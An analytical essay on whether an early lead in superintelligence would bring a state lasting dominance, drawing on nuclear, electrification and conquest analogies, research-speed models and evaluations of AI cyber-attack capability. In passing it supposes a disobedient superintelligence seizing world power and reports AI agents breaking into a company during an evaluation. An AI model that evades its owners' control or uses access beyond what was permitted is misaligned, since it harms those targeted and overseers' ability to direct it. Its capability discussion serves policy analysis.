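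Controlling fissile material did not preserve a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The *Foreign Affairs* essay in Minval Politika lists India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan as states that were determined to get the bomb and did. Several others gave up, more because of American pressure or the cost than because of treaties. So a leader in AI should not expect to shut out a determined great power permanently by withholding chips, which makes lasting dominance less likely.

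While a lead in chips lasts, however, it may be worth more than a lead in plutonium. Klyman and Piliero say that the advantages of AI, unlike those of nuclear weapons, do not plateau. A state that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from another thousand warheads. But with another million chips, it could run more copies of an automated scientist, which would make it more likely to achieve dominance as long as the extra copies kept making useful discoveries.

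A developer can also copy a trained model onto every suitable chip it owns at almost no cost, whereas the United States had to build each atomic bomb separately. The software would therefore not be scarce in the way that atomic bombs were under Truman, although factories would still have to build drones and missile interceptors.

Copying also helps everyone behind the leader. A country that gives another reactors, centrifuges and scientists will probably attract attention, and the recipient still needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver its bomb. Nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has put it online. Klyman and Piliero observed in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download, and that users could cheaply remove their safeguards. A superintelligent system would presumably be more heavily guarded, but Los Alamos was heavily guarded too, and spies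 there still passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Easy copying would thus strengthen the leader early on but make its lead harder to keep.

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have kept control of them, whereas companies build most advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. The state required Manhattan Project scientists to work in isolation, but AI companies have their staff and computers outside secure government sites, which makes them easier for foreign spies to reach. The Modern War Institute article also raises the possibility of a company refusing to share an important technology with the US government. Companies also make money by selling their models widely.

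Private ownership makes dominance by a state less likely. The American government does not automatically share in an American company's lead, and the company's customers may include the people the government wants to stay ahead of. The government could use emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel a company's help, but it would have to decide to do so in time. Private ownership also raises a problem of command, which Gibbons illustrates by comparing the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch.

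Finally, a bomb does nothing until somebody uses it. Rehman remarks that even the accidental doomsday device feared during the Cold War was "a rudimentary object". Nuclear security uses chains of command, locks and treaties to control people. The owners of a superintelligence would also have to control the system itself, which might outwit them.

Probably the most important difference is that a superintelligence could make and carry out plans, and the effect of this depends on whether it obeys its owners. An obedient system could plan how to use the advantage it gave them and design its own successors, neither of which a nuclear weapon can do. A disobedient one might dominate the world itself instead of giving that power to its owners. Even doubt about its obedience would weaken the leading country's position, because a government that is unsure of its system has good reason not to risk a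 war that depends on it.

### What the analogy is good for

The best defence of the nuclear analogy is that it can be useful even if the technologies differ. Hatz accepts most of the differences but argues that the comparison still gives people a vocabulary for strategic competition. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combine the dilemma of a nuclear arms race with the economics of patent races. In their model, investment in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Boudreaux and colleagues draw a warning from nuclear history, concluding from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not accept an arrangement that locks in one country's lead. Because serious people discussed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, it is also easier to discuss equally radical ideas now.

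Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is not a specific weapon, but that they do see possible arms races in military uses of AI.

The analogy is stronger still as a guide to how a new technology can upset strategy. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that nuclear weapons had changed the purpose of the military, which until then had been to win wars. "From now on," he wrote, "its chief purpose must be to avert them." The historian Niall Ferguson thinks AI calls for rethinking on that scale. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), he wishes for a successor to Henry Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), which explained why threats of all-out nuclear war lacked credibility. Kissinger's book came out twelve years after Hiroshima. If strategists needed that long to think through a weapon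 whose basic effect everyone understood, they could easily be too slow with superintelligence.

Kluth worries that even the Cold War may be too hopeful a model. Rivals who face the same dilemma repeatedly can learn to coexist, as the superpowers did, but he doubts AI will stay stable long enough for that. He prefers Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline, where either can raise the risk of a fire that neither wants.

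These are good reasons to study nuclear history before superintelligence exists, but not to expect its first owner to win. The bomb forced every major power to rethink its strategy, but the United States, which had it first, still did not dominate the Soviet Union.

### Electricity and the conquistadors

People who expect AI to spread slowly usually compare it to electricity instead of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a much more dramatic analogy with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Both analogies can be examined in the same way, for how superintelligence resembles each and how it differs.

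| Property | Electricity | The Spanish in Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Range of use | Almost every industry and household | Mostly war: steel, horses, gunpowder and ships |
| Visible threshold | None; use grew over decades | Obvious soon after contact |
| Scarce inputs | Nothing that one country could withhold for long | Steel, horses and gunpowder, which the Aztecs could not produce |
| Copying | Foreign engineers soon built their own systems | The Aztecs used captured swords but could not make more |
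| Owner | Mostly companies and cities | An expedition under Hernán Cortés, who defied the governor of Cuba |
| Acts by itself | No | Yes; the conquerors were people with their own aims |

Electricity matches today's AI well on everything except the last property. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that American factories needed about forty years after the first power stations to get the full benefit of electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom the Modern War Institute article cites, concludes that a state's ability to absorb such a technology often matters more than its ability to invent it. People who use this analogy assume that several countries will get the technology at roughly the same time.

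Unlike a generator, though, a superintelligence might be able to redesign a factory. If it did most of the adapting itself, the forty years could become much shorter. The analogy is therefore weakest for the ability that would most distinguish superintelligence from existing AI. Chakravorti (2026) rejects electrification as the model for another reason. He thinks AI has more in common with nuclear weapons because of its systemic risks, the need for coordination, and early years full of brinkmanship, speculation and inadequate institutions. But these similarities in danger and politics don't establish how large the leader's advantage would be.

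The nuclear gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was large but easy to close. The Soviet Union needed only one bomb to end the American monopoly, and then enough deliverable weapons to deter an attack, even if its stockpile was smaller. If superintelligence worked the same way, the second state to get it would soon cancel most of the first state's advantage.

The conquistador analogy depends on a technological gap that the weaker side cannot close before the war is over. Spain and the Aztecs had developed separately for thousands of years, and the Aztecs had no way to strike Spain. Even so, technology alone was not enough for the Spanish to win. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The next year the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, and his forces suffered heavy losses. He took the city in 1521 with the help of tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, after smallpox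 had killed a large part of the population.

American and Chinese AI developers are months or perhaps a few years apart, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner likens the advantage from a lead of that size to the conquistadors', assuming that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Even at that speed, the leader would be a century ahead only of a rival that had made no progress. A rival that started its own intelligence explosion a year later would also be advancing by decades, and the gap would depend on how much the leader could do in that year.

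## Why one system could bring an advantage in many fields

How much a leader could do with a year's head start depends partly on whether one system would raise capability in every advanced field.

### How one system could reach every sector

Drug companies, chip makers, shipyards and military staffs all employ people to decide what to try, design it, work out why it failed and plan the next attempt. Such people are scarce and take many years to train. A superintelligence could do this work, in as many copies as its owner's chips could run. A government that owned one could also reassign copies from chemistry to submarine design in an afternoon, while its human chemists would need years of retraining.

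Gains in one sector would then help the others. Better chips would run more copies of the AI system, better robots would build chip factories and power stations, and more electricity would run more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call the result an "industrial explosion". They expect it to start gradually, with AI systems designing the robots and managing the people who build the first ones. Growth would speed up once machines could make most of the parts for more machines. Even then, industry would expand more slowly than software can spread. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a lead time of one to three years for a new power station or high-tech factory, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in ten months.

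According to *Against racing to AGI*, people who want to race for AGI think that automated labour speeds up economic and technological progress, and that a huge lead in both then becomes a military lead.

The atomic bomb did not bring an advantage in many fields. The American stockpile did not improve medicine or steelmaking, and a larger one would not have either. The Manhattan Project did have useful by-products, such as the radioactive isotopes that its Oak Ridge reactor supplied to hospitals and laboratories from 1946. But those came from the reactor and the people who ran it, and a country could have had them without building a bomb.

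All of this requires one system to be good at very different kinds of work. Recent AI models provide some evidence that this is possible. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that marked improvements in mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks tend to come at the same time. If that continues, the paper argues, the group that reaches one threshold first will be the first to reach many. But models do all of these tasks on a computer, mostly with text, so the correlation is much weaker evidence that one system could also run a laboratory or a shipyard. The paper also considers "spiky AI", which would have extraordinary abilities only in narrow areas, and gives cybersecurity as an example of rapid improvement in one area.

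### Three dimensions of state power

For the same paper, OpenAI's researchers interviewed former officials, generals and the heads of weapons laboratories about how AI might affect relations between states. The researchers group the effects under three dimensions of state power.

The first field is deterrence and the projection of force. Pruet and colleagues suppose that from 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first deployment, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why they worry about armed forces that plan decades ahead.

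AI could also change which resources support national power. Before the First World War, German chemists found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which reduced Germany's need for imported saltpetre to make explosives. AI might similarly reduce the need for imported rare earths, and it could make computing power a vital resource. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing capacity could make scientific discoveries decisively faster, but leave the question open. They suggest that governments track how much AI output a country can sustain and how long it would take to redirect its computers in an emergency.

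The last is a state's ability to understand its situation and adapt to it. British codebreakers discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, until outside researchers discovered it independently. A sufficiently good AI could in principle rediscover many such technical secrets without espionage. It might also plan further ahead than an opponent and lure them into a move that turned out badly only many steps later.

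A nuclear weapon contributes almost entirely to the first dimension, whereas superintelligence might contribute to all three. But Pruet and colleagues are describing possibilities, and they acknowledge that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in persuading governments that its products matter to national power.

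The case for an advantage is weaker in strategy than in research. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that no AI will reliably predict the outcome of anything as complex as a war, because it would lack the information it needed and have no real cases to test its forecasts on. An opponent can also be deliberately unpredictable. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between routes of attack, no AI can know the route before the order goes out.

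### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will more likely than not bring about a century's worth of technological progress, measured at the average rate of the past hundred years, in a decade. That decade would begin soon after AI systems can together do as much of the thinking in research as all human researchers do.

In early 2025, the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. One estimate based on these trends and falling prices is that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these would increase the number of AI "researchers" 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent.

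More researchers do not produce progress in proportion to their numbers. They make the easy discoveries first, and people working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is total research effort, A is the current level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, allows for duplicated research, and the exponent β, set at 2.4, allows for discoveries becoming harder to find. When research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40 percent a year, reaching about 620 times its original level after ten years.

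The conservative scenario goes far beyond this. In it, developers can no longer enlarge their training runs and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. According to the equation, that would bring more than 300 years of progress.

Research also needs laboratories, materials and time, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also model it with a weight of 0.7 on thinking and 0.3 on physical work and equipment. Allowing some margin, they conclude that a ten thousand-fold increase in thinking would be enough, even if physical work and equipment did not grow at all.

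This result depends on how the two inputs combine. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's version, enough extra thought can always make up for a shortage of equipment, so a billion more astronomers would keep speeding up discovery even if they all shared one telescope. In a footnote, they consider an alternative suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which researchers increasingly run out of useful things to do while they wait for experiments. The same ten-million-fold increase then makes progress only about thirteen times as fast, even before accounting for discoveries getting harder to find. They concede that in this version "the case no longer seems clear".

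The estimate is also an average over all technology. Its proponents point out that slow fields need not hold down the average, because mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply a century of progress even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still. This defends the estimate well but does little to support the assumption that progress would be broad, since a state could make a century of average progress in a decade and still lack new drugs and ships.

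### Why fields would not speed up equally

A simple formula shows how much the slow parts of a project matter. Computer engineers know it as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 used the idea to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. If s is the share of a project's time that AI cannot shorten, and AI does everything else k times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

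The table uses k = 100, so AI does everything it can speed up a hundred times as fast. The shares are illustrative.

| Share of time AI cannot shorten (s) | Overall speed-up | New length of a ten-year project | Limit for an infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 17 times | 7 months | 20 times |
| 0.3 | about 3.3 times | 3.1 years | 3.3 times |
| 0.7 | about 1.4 times | 7 years | 1.4 times |

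Software might belong in the top row and a new class of warship in the bottom row. Once s, the share of the work that AI can't speed up, is substantial, raising k, the speed-up on the rest, hardly helps. With s at 0.3, raising k from 100 to 10,000 increases the overall speed-up by about 2 percent. Cutting s to 0.1 while k stays at 100 would nearly triple the overall speed-up, to about 9 times.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to hardware design. If engineers spend a fifth of their time writing the design, a tool that writes twenty times as fast makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast, and an instant tool would make it only 1.25 times as fast. The paper presents this as an illustration and warns that real workflows are not serial. Engineers can test one part while they design another, and AI may speed up the testing too.

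*The Novelty Bottleneck*, another 2026 paper, applies the same mathematics to people working with AI agents. The slow share is the part of a task new enough to need human judgement. Under Gustafson's law, which the paper mentions as a counterpoint, extra capacity can go into doing more things in the same time instead of one thing sooner. This matters for breadth because a state might run hundreds of weapons programmes side by side, each only three times as fast as today, and still overwhelm a rival by their number. The programmes would compete for the same test ranges and shipyards, though.

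Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) reviewed reports of AI speeding up research in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They concluded that future systems might do cognitive tasks in biomedical research up to 100 times as fast and physical tasks up to 25 times as fast. At those speeds, a project that now splits its time equally between the two would go 40 times as fast. But if a tenth of its time goes on waits that nothing can shorten, such as for cells to grow or a permit to arrive, and the rest is split equally, it would go only about 8 times as fast.

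In one project that Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed, an AI-directed laboratory engineered proteins in six months, compared with the usual six to twelve. Shipping delays took up some of that time. The developers thought better planning could cut the work to two months, and continuous operation to a week or two. Many of the larger figures in the review come from developers describing their own systems, often on single tasks that suited those systems. The eight senior biomedical researchers whom the team consulted doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments, but found large gains in writing and publishing papers more plausible.

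AI itself also improves unevenly. In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues wrote that progress had so far favoured problems with clear right and wrong answers, like those in mathematics and science. Developers can train a model on such problems because they can score its attempts. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but someone has to make a new material to find out whether it works. Pruet and colleagues found that AI was beginning to show promise in the search for better superconductors, which could make submarines easier to detect, but had produced no confirmed breakthrough.

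### Whether the slow share could shrink

Some critics think the slow part of the work will limit progress in almost every field that matters. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe a long causal chain between a more capable AI and any effect on society. The benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not when they develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to hold even if AI learns to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system.

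Fearon applies this argument to the military. If an AI has a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people still have to build the factories and settle a thousand small policy questions, and the armed forces then have to make thousands more decisions before they can use the swarm. These people want different things and keep information to themselves, so a better design does not settle their disputes. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, made much the same point to OpenAI's interviewers when he compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

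Design can take up only a small part of a project's time, as it did with the covid vaccines. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between, but some went on procedure. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead.

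The best reply is that s is not fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI researchers to get more out of old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put enormous effort into choosing the most informative experiments. Robots could then run these experiments day and night. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as by hand. Organisational delays could shrink too, since governments often waive their own rules when frightened enough.

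How convincing this argument is depends on what causes the delay. Robots and money can relieve a shortage of technicians or equipment. Other delays are part of the research question, as when researchers want to know whether a treatment is still safe after five years. A simulation could replace that wait only if researchers understood the body well enough to trust the simulation, and they would first have to check it against real patients. Delays caused by people are harder to shorten than shortages but easier than these waits. An AI could draft every permit overnight, but all eight of Hebenstreit and colleagues' experts named scientists' adoption of new tools as a critical bottleneck.

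The bottleneck objection therefore weakens the breadth assumption but does not refute it. A rival without superintelligence would face the same delays and would also take longer to do the thinking. In a field where s is 0.7, a project that takes the rival ten years would take the leader seven. Finishing three years earlier could be a serious military advantage, but the leader would not have it until the seven years had passed.

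### All at once or field by field

If the leading state starts one project from each row of the table on the same day, one produces results after 7 months, another after about 3 years and the last after 7 years. All three advantages come from the same system, but the state gains them years apart. For most of the first three years it is far ahead in one field, while its ships, missiles and factories are much the same as before.

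During that period, a rival can still compensate with strength in other fields, though Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would prevent this. The rival may also copy the early results before the later ones arrive. But if abilities keep improving together, as Pruet and colleagues have observed so far, the rival has reason to expect many more breakthroughs after the first.

The order in which the leading state gains its advantages affects what its rival does. If offensive tools come first, the leader can do great damage before it can protect itself from retaliation, so the rival has a warning while its arsenal still works. If protection comes first, the warning may come too late to be useful. The leader can do software research unseen inside a data centre, but a rival will probably spot new factories and launch sites by satellite, so the leader might gain its least visible advantages first.

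Pruet and colleagues illustrate the rival's choice between attacking and waiting with two countries, one of them permanently behind in AI. If the benefits come gradually, the trailing country loses by attacking and can tolerate the result of waiting. If AI quickly brings a decisive advantage, waiting may leave it worse off than a preventive attack would. If the gains arrive field by field, it could face this choice several times, each time with a different guess about what comes next.

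Rendall and colleagues note that since Thucydides, analysts of international relations have seen uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power as a cause of war. AI could make those shifts frequent and hard to measure, and leaders would have little time to judge each one. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if twentieth-century events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

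The leader would also face a difficult choice about timing. If its first large gain were in cyber operations, for example, it would have to decide whether to use that gain before rivals repaired their defences, even though its own new missile defences might still be years away.

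## Cyber operations and conventional war

A leader in AI whose first big gain was in cyber operations could use it quickly, because a program for attacking a network can be run the day it works. A new tank or missile takes longer to become useful, since militaries have to build it in quantity and train soldiers to fight with it. The assumption that a lead in AI can quickly be converted into military power is therefore much more plausible for cyber operations than for conventional war.

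### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking abilities since 2023. In one test, a model gets access to a simulated corporate network and has to take it over, which requires a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the first model to succeed was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

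A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The later Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to compare these models reliably, but two years earlier the best models could barely do beginners' tasks.

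AISI also measures cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the longest tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. All of these figures are rough. AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models solved nearly all of them, so it can't tell how long a task they could manage.

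Models also do better with more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in computing power improved results by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. A state with far more chips than its rival could therefore get better results from the same model, though each further improvement would need ten times as much computing power as the one before.

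On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) assigns this level to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI initially planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and then to let more defenders use them.

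The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But OpenAI's own testers found that Astra could break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These findings don't conflict, because the targets were different and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Together they are good evidence that Astra threatens widely used commercial software, but neither company tested it against an army's systems.

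### From a test network to a defended military

AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

An attacker who wants to disable a military has to get into its networks and stay hidden, possibly for months, until the right moment. When Irregular tested the ability to avoid detection separately, Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, although Astra was clearly better on most of Irregular's other measures. A superintelligence might be far better at hiding, but progress in finding flaws doesn't guarantee progress in avoiding detection, which is the most important skill against an alert opponent.

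A military also has many networks. Suppose an attacker has to disable ten of them at once and has a 60 percent chance against each, the same as the later Mythos Preview's success rate in AISI's test. If the chances are independent, the attacker disables all ten about 0.6 percent of the time. Even with a 95 percent chance against each network, the attacker succeeds only about 60 percent of the time. Real networks often share software, so one flaw might open several of them, and the attacker may not need to disable all ten. But an attack that needs every part to work at the same time is much harder than one that can be retried after a failure.

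In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that states can answer such threats by "air-gapping" their most important systems, or keeping them physically disconnected from other networks. He is writing about nuclear command systems, but an air force could use the same defence. Air-gapping can fail. The Stuxnet program, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached Iranian uranium centrifuges that had no connection to the internet. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of them in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

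In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian armed forces used. Ukrainian units had other ways to communicate, and the first Starlink satellite terminals arrived within days. The Russian army failed to take Kyiv. A much better attack might have done more, but the case shows how people, unlike the computers in a simulation, work around a broken system.

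There is some evidence that military systems are easier targets than this suggests. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that testers had found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the major weapons under development that they examined between 2012 and 2017, often using quite simple tools. The danger from AI agents also extends beyond simulations. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

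A cyber attack usually disables systems for hours or weeks. To turn that into a victory, the attacker needs aircraft, missiles or troops ready to move before the other side recovers. A country that had only just built a superintelligence would have to rely on the forces it already had. Those might be enough to defeat a small country, but a few days of confusion in China or the United States would leave most of the victim's ships and missiles intact and give it a strong reason to retaliate.

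### Whether defenders regain the advantage

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. When AISI tried several frontier models on its own systems, all of them found weaknesses worth fixing. UK government teams had a similar experience, and their account of it, *When AI leaves the lab*, reports that how they organised the work mattered more than which model they used. With a good enough process, many models near the frontier scanned code about as well as the best ones. If this remains true, a state whose AI is somewhat behind could still find many of the flaws that the leader would exploit.

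Defenders have other advantages. They can examine their own source code and system plans, which an attacker may have to steal or guess. Once a software company fixes a flaw, it can send the repair to every customer. A sufficiently capable AI might eventually write software with so few flaws that an attacker would gain little from being better at finding them.

Repairs can be slow to install on military systems. An office worker can update a laptop overnight, but a navy has to test any change to a ship's combat system and may have to wait until the ship returns to port. Some weapons run on software whose authors retired years ago. Until a repair is installed, an attacker that has found the flaw can use it even if the defender has found it too. Defenders therefore have a better chance in the long run than in the first months after a big jump in AI ability, and the fast version of Aschenbrenner's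 argument depends on those months.

Rivals would also be catching up during those months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best downloadable models had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were both Chinese. They had not yet matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether they would.

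The leader would have to decide whether to report flaws in software that both sides use. Reporting them so that companies could fix them would protect its rival's economy as well as its own, while keeping them secret would leave it exposed if the rival's AI also found them. So a large lead in finding flaws would not give it an equally large lead in security.

### The Gulf War as a model

Aschenbrenner's main evidence about conventional war is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. In Situational Awareness, he says the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. The coalition had better sensors, guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked in dust and darkness. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

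His broad picture of a lopsided victory is right, but several of the figures need correcting or explaining.

| Aschenbrenner's figure | What histories of the war add |
|---|---|
| A lead of 20–30 years | This fits Iraq's many tanks of 1950s design. Its best tank, the T-72, entered Soviet service in 1973, seven years before the first American M1. |
| The coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers | The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) estimated that only 200,000 or so Iraqi troops remained in the area when the ground war began. The coalition had several times as many. |
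| A 100-hour ground war | Correct, but it followed 38 days of bombing. |
| 292 coalition dead | This is close to the usual American total for the whole war, including accidents, which caused about half of the deaths. |
| 20,000–50,000 Iraqi dead | Estimates vary widely, and several later ones are near or below the bottom of this range. |
| Hundreds of thousands of other Iraqis wounded or captured | The coalition took about 86,000 prisoners. Nobody has a reliable count of the wounded. |

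The political scientist Stephen Biddle studied why coalition losses in the 1991 Gulf War were so low in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He counted 240 coalition dead among about 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its quick victory of 1967. Air supremacy helped enormously. Bombing destroyed many vehicles, cut off supplies and led thousands of Iraqi soldiers to desert. But thousands of armoured vehicles survived, and some units of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, stood and fought but did almost no damage.

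Biddle's explanation combines new technology with a very large difference in skill. One of his main cases is the battle of 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry force quickly destroyed much of a Republican Guard brigade. The Iraqis had dug their tanks in badly and had not posted lookouts far enough forward to warn them. The American crews' training and thermal sights let them take full advantage of these mistakes. When analysts reran the battle in a computer simulation, American losses rose sharply if either the Americans lost their technical advantages or the Iraqis avoided their worst mistakes.

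If Biddle is right, the same weapons would have achieved much less against a skilled army. NATO faced such an army in 1999, when it bombed Serbian forces in Kosovo for 78 days. The Serbs dispersed, hid their vehicles, built decoys and withdrew with most of their army intact. The bombing did eventually make Serbia give way, but it didn't destroy the Serbian ground forces as the coalition had destroyed Iraq's. China's army has not fought a major war since 1979, and nobody outside it knows how skilled it would be.

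There are two good replies to Biddle. First, a superintelligence might supply skill as well as technology, by planning operations, training crews or flying aircraft itself. Second, the technological gap could be much bigger than it was in 1991. The best cavalry regiment of 1914, even if well dug in, would have had no chance against an American armoured division of 1991.

The coalition won the Gulf War with weapons its forces already had and were trained to use. The M1 tank programme began in 1972, and the F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981. The coalition also had more than five months to move its forces to Saudi Arabia, and Iraq did little to stop it. Aschenbrenner compares a lead in AI research with this lead in weapons that had been in service for years. The comparison works only if the side with the research lead can build the weapons and train people to use them before that lead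 runs out.

His other example is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which he says the defenders stopped "99%" of 300 missiles. More than half of the roughly 300 weapons were slow drones, and Israel had several days' warning and help from the United States, Britain, France and Jordan. When Iran launched about 200 ballistic missiles that October, with much less warning, dozens got through. Both attacks show the value of good defences, but their results differed more because of Iran's choice of weapons and timing than because of any change in technology.

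### Why armies change slowly

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2023) that scholars of military innovation pay too much attention to single inventions such as the aircraft carrier. They think the deepest changes come from general-purpose technologies such as steam, electricity and computers. They predict that the effects of these technologies on armed forces are broad, arrive late, and are often indirect, because the technology first makes civilian industry more productive. They also predict that states with a strong industrial base in the new technology gain the most. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow the same pattern.

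Electricity is their main case. Armies and navies used it early for telegraphs, searchlights and moving gun turrets, but they needed decades to get radio into most tanks and aircraft and to learn to command forces with it. Meanwhile, civilian factories running on electric motors made more and better weapons of every kind. No country won a war by being first to generate electricity. Pruet and colleagues give an older example. Inventors developed the marine chronometer to help merchant ships find their longitude, and navies then used it to reach places that had been safe from them.

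One reason for the delay is the thousands of small decisions that Fearon says lie between an idea and a working weapon. Another is doctrine, the rules and habits by which an army fights. In 1940 France had more tanks than Germany, and many were better armed and armoured. But France spread most of its tanks among its infantry, while Germany concentrated its own in armoured divisions with radios and close air support. An AI could probably have written the French army a better doctrine in an hour, but French generals would still have had to believe the AI, overrule colleagues who disagreed, and retrain their men. Pruet and colleagues quote an expert who thinks American officials lack belief in AI more than they lack information about it.

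Defeat or fear can make militaries adopt new technology faster. Ukrainian brigades have rebuilt their tactics around small drones since 2022 and sometimes change their equipment within weeks, because soldiers talk directly to the people who make it. The Pentagon normally takes years to move a large weapon from approval to service. Such delays are partly a choice, and a government that believed superintelligence was about to decide its future might accept risks it refuses in peacetime, though equally frightened rivals might change just as fast.

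### Automated factories

Situational Awareness answers the production objection with robot factories that build more robot factories. The value of a lead would then depend on how quickly the number of factories doubles. Over a two-year lead, the leader's factories would increase fourfold if they doubled every year and 256-fold if they doubled every three months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of one to three years for a high-tech factory suggests that the early doublings would be slow. Machine tools, power lines and refined metals also take time to supply. A superintelligence could design simpler factories and avoid many mistakes, so later doublings might be much faster. Nobody has built a factory that can make most of its own parts, let alone a copy of itself, so any figure for the doubling time is a guess.

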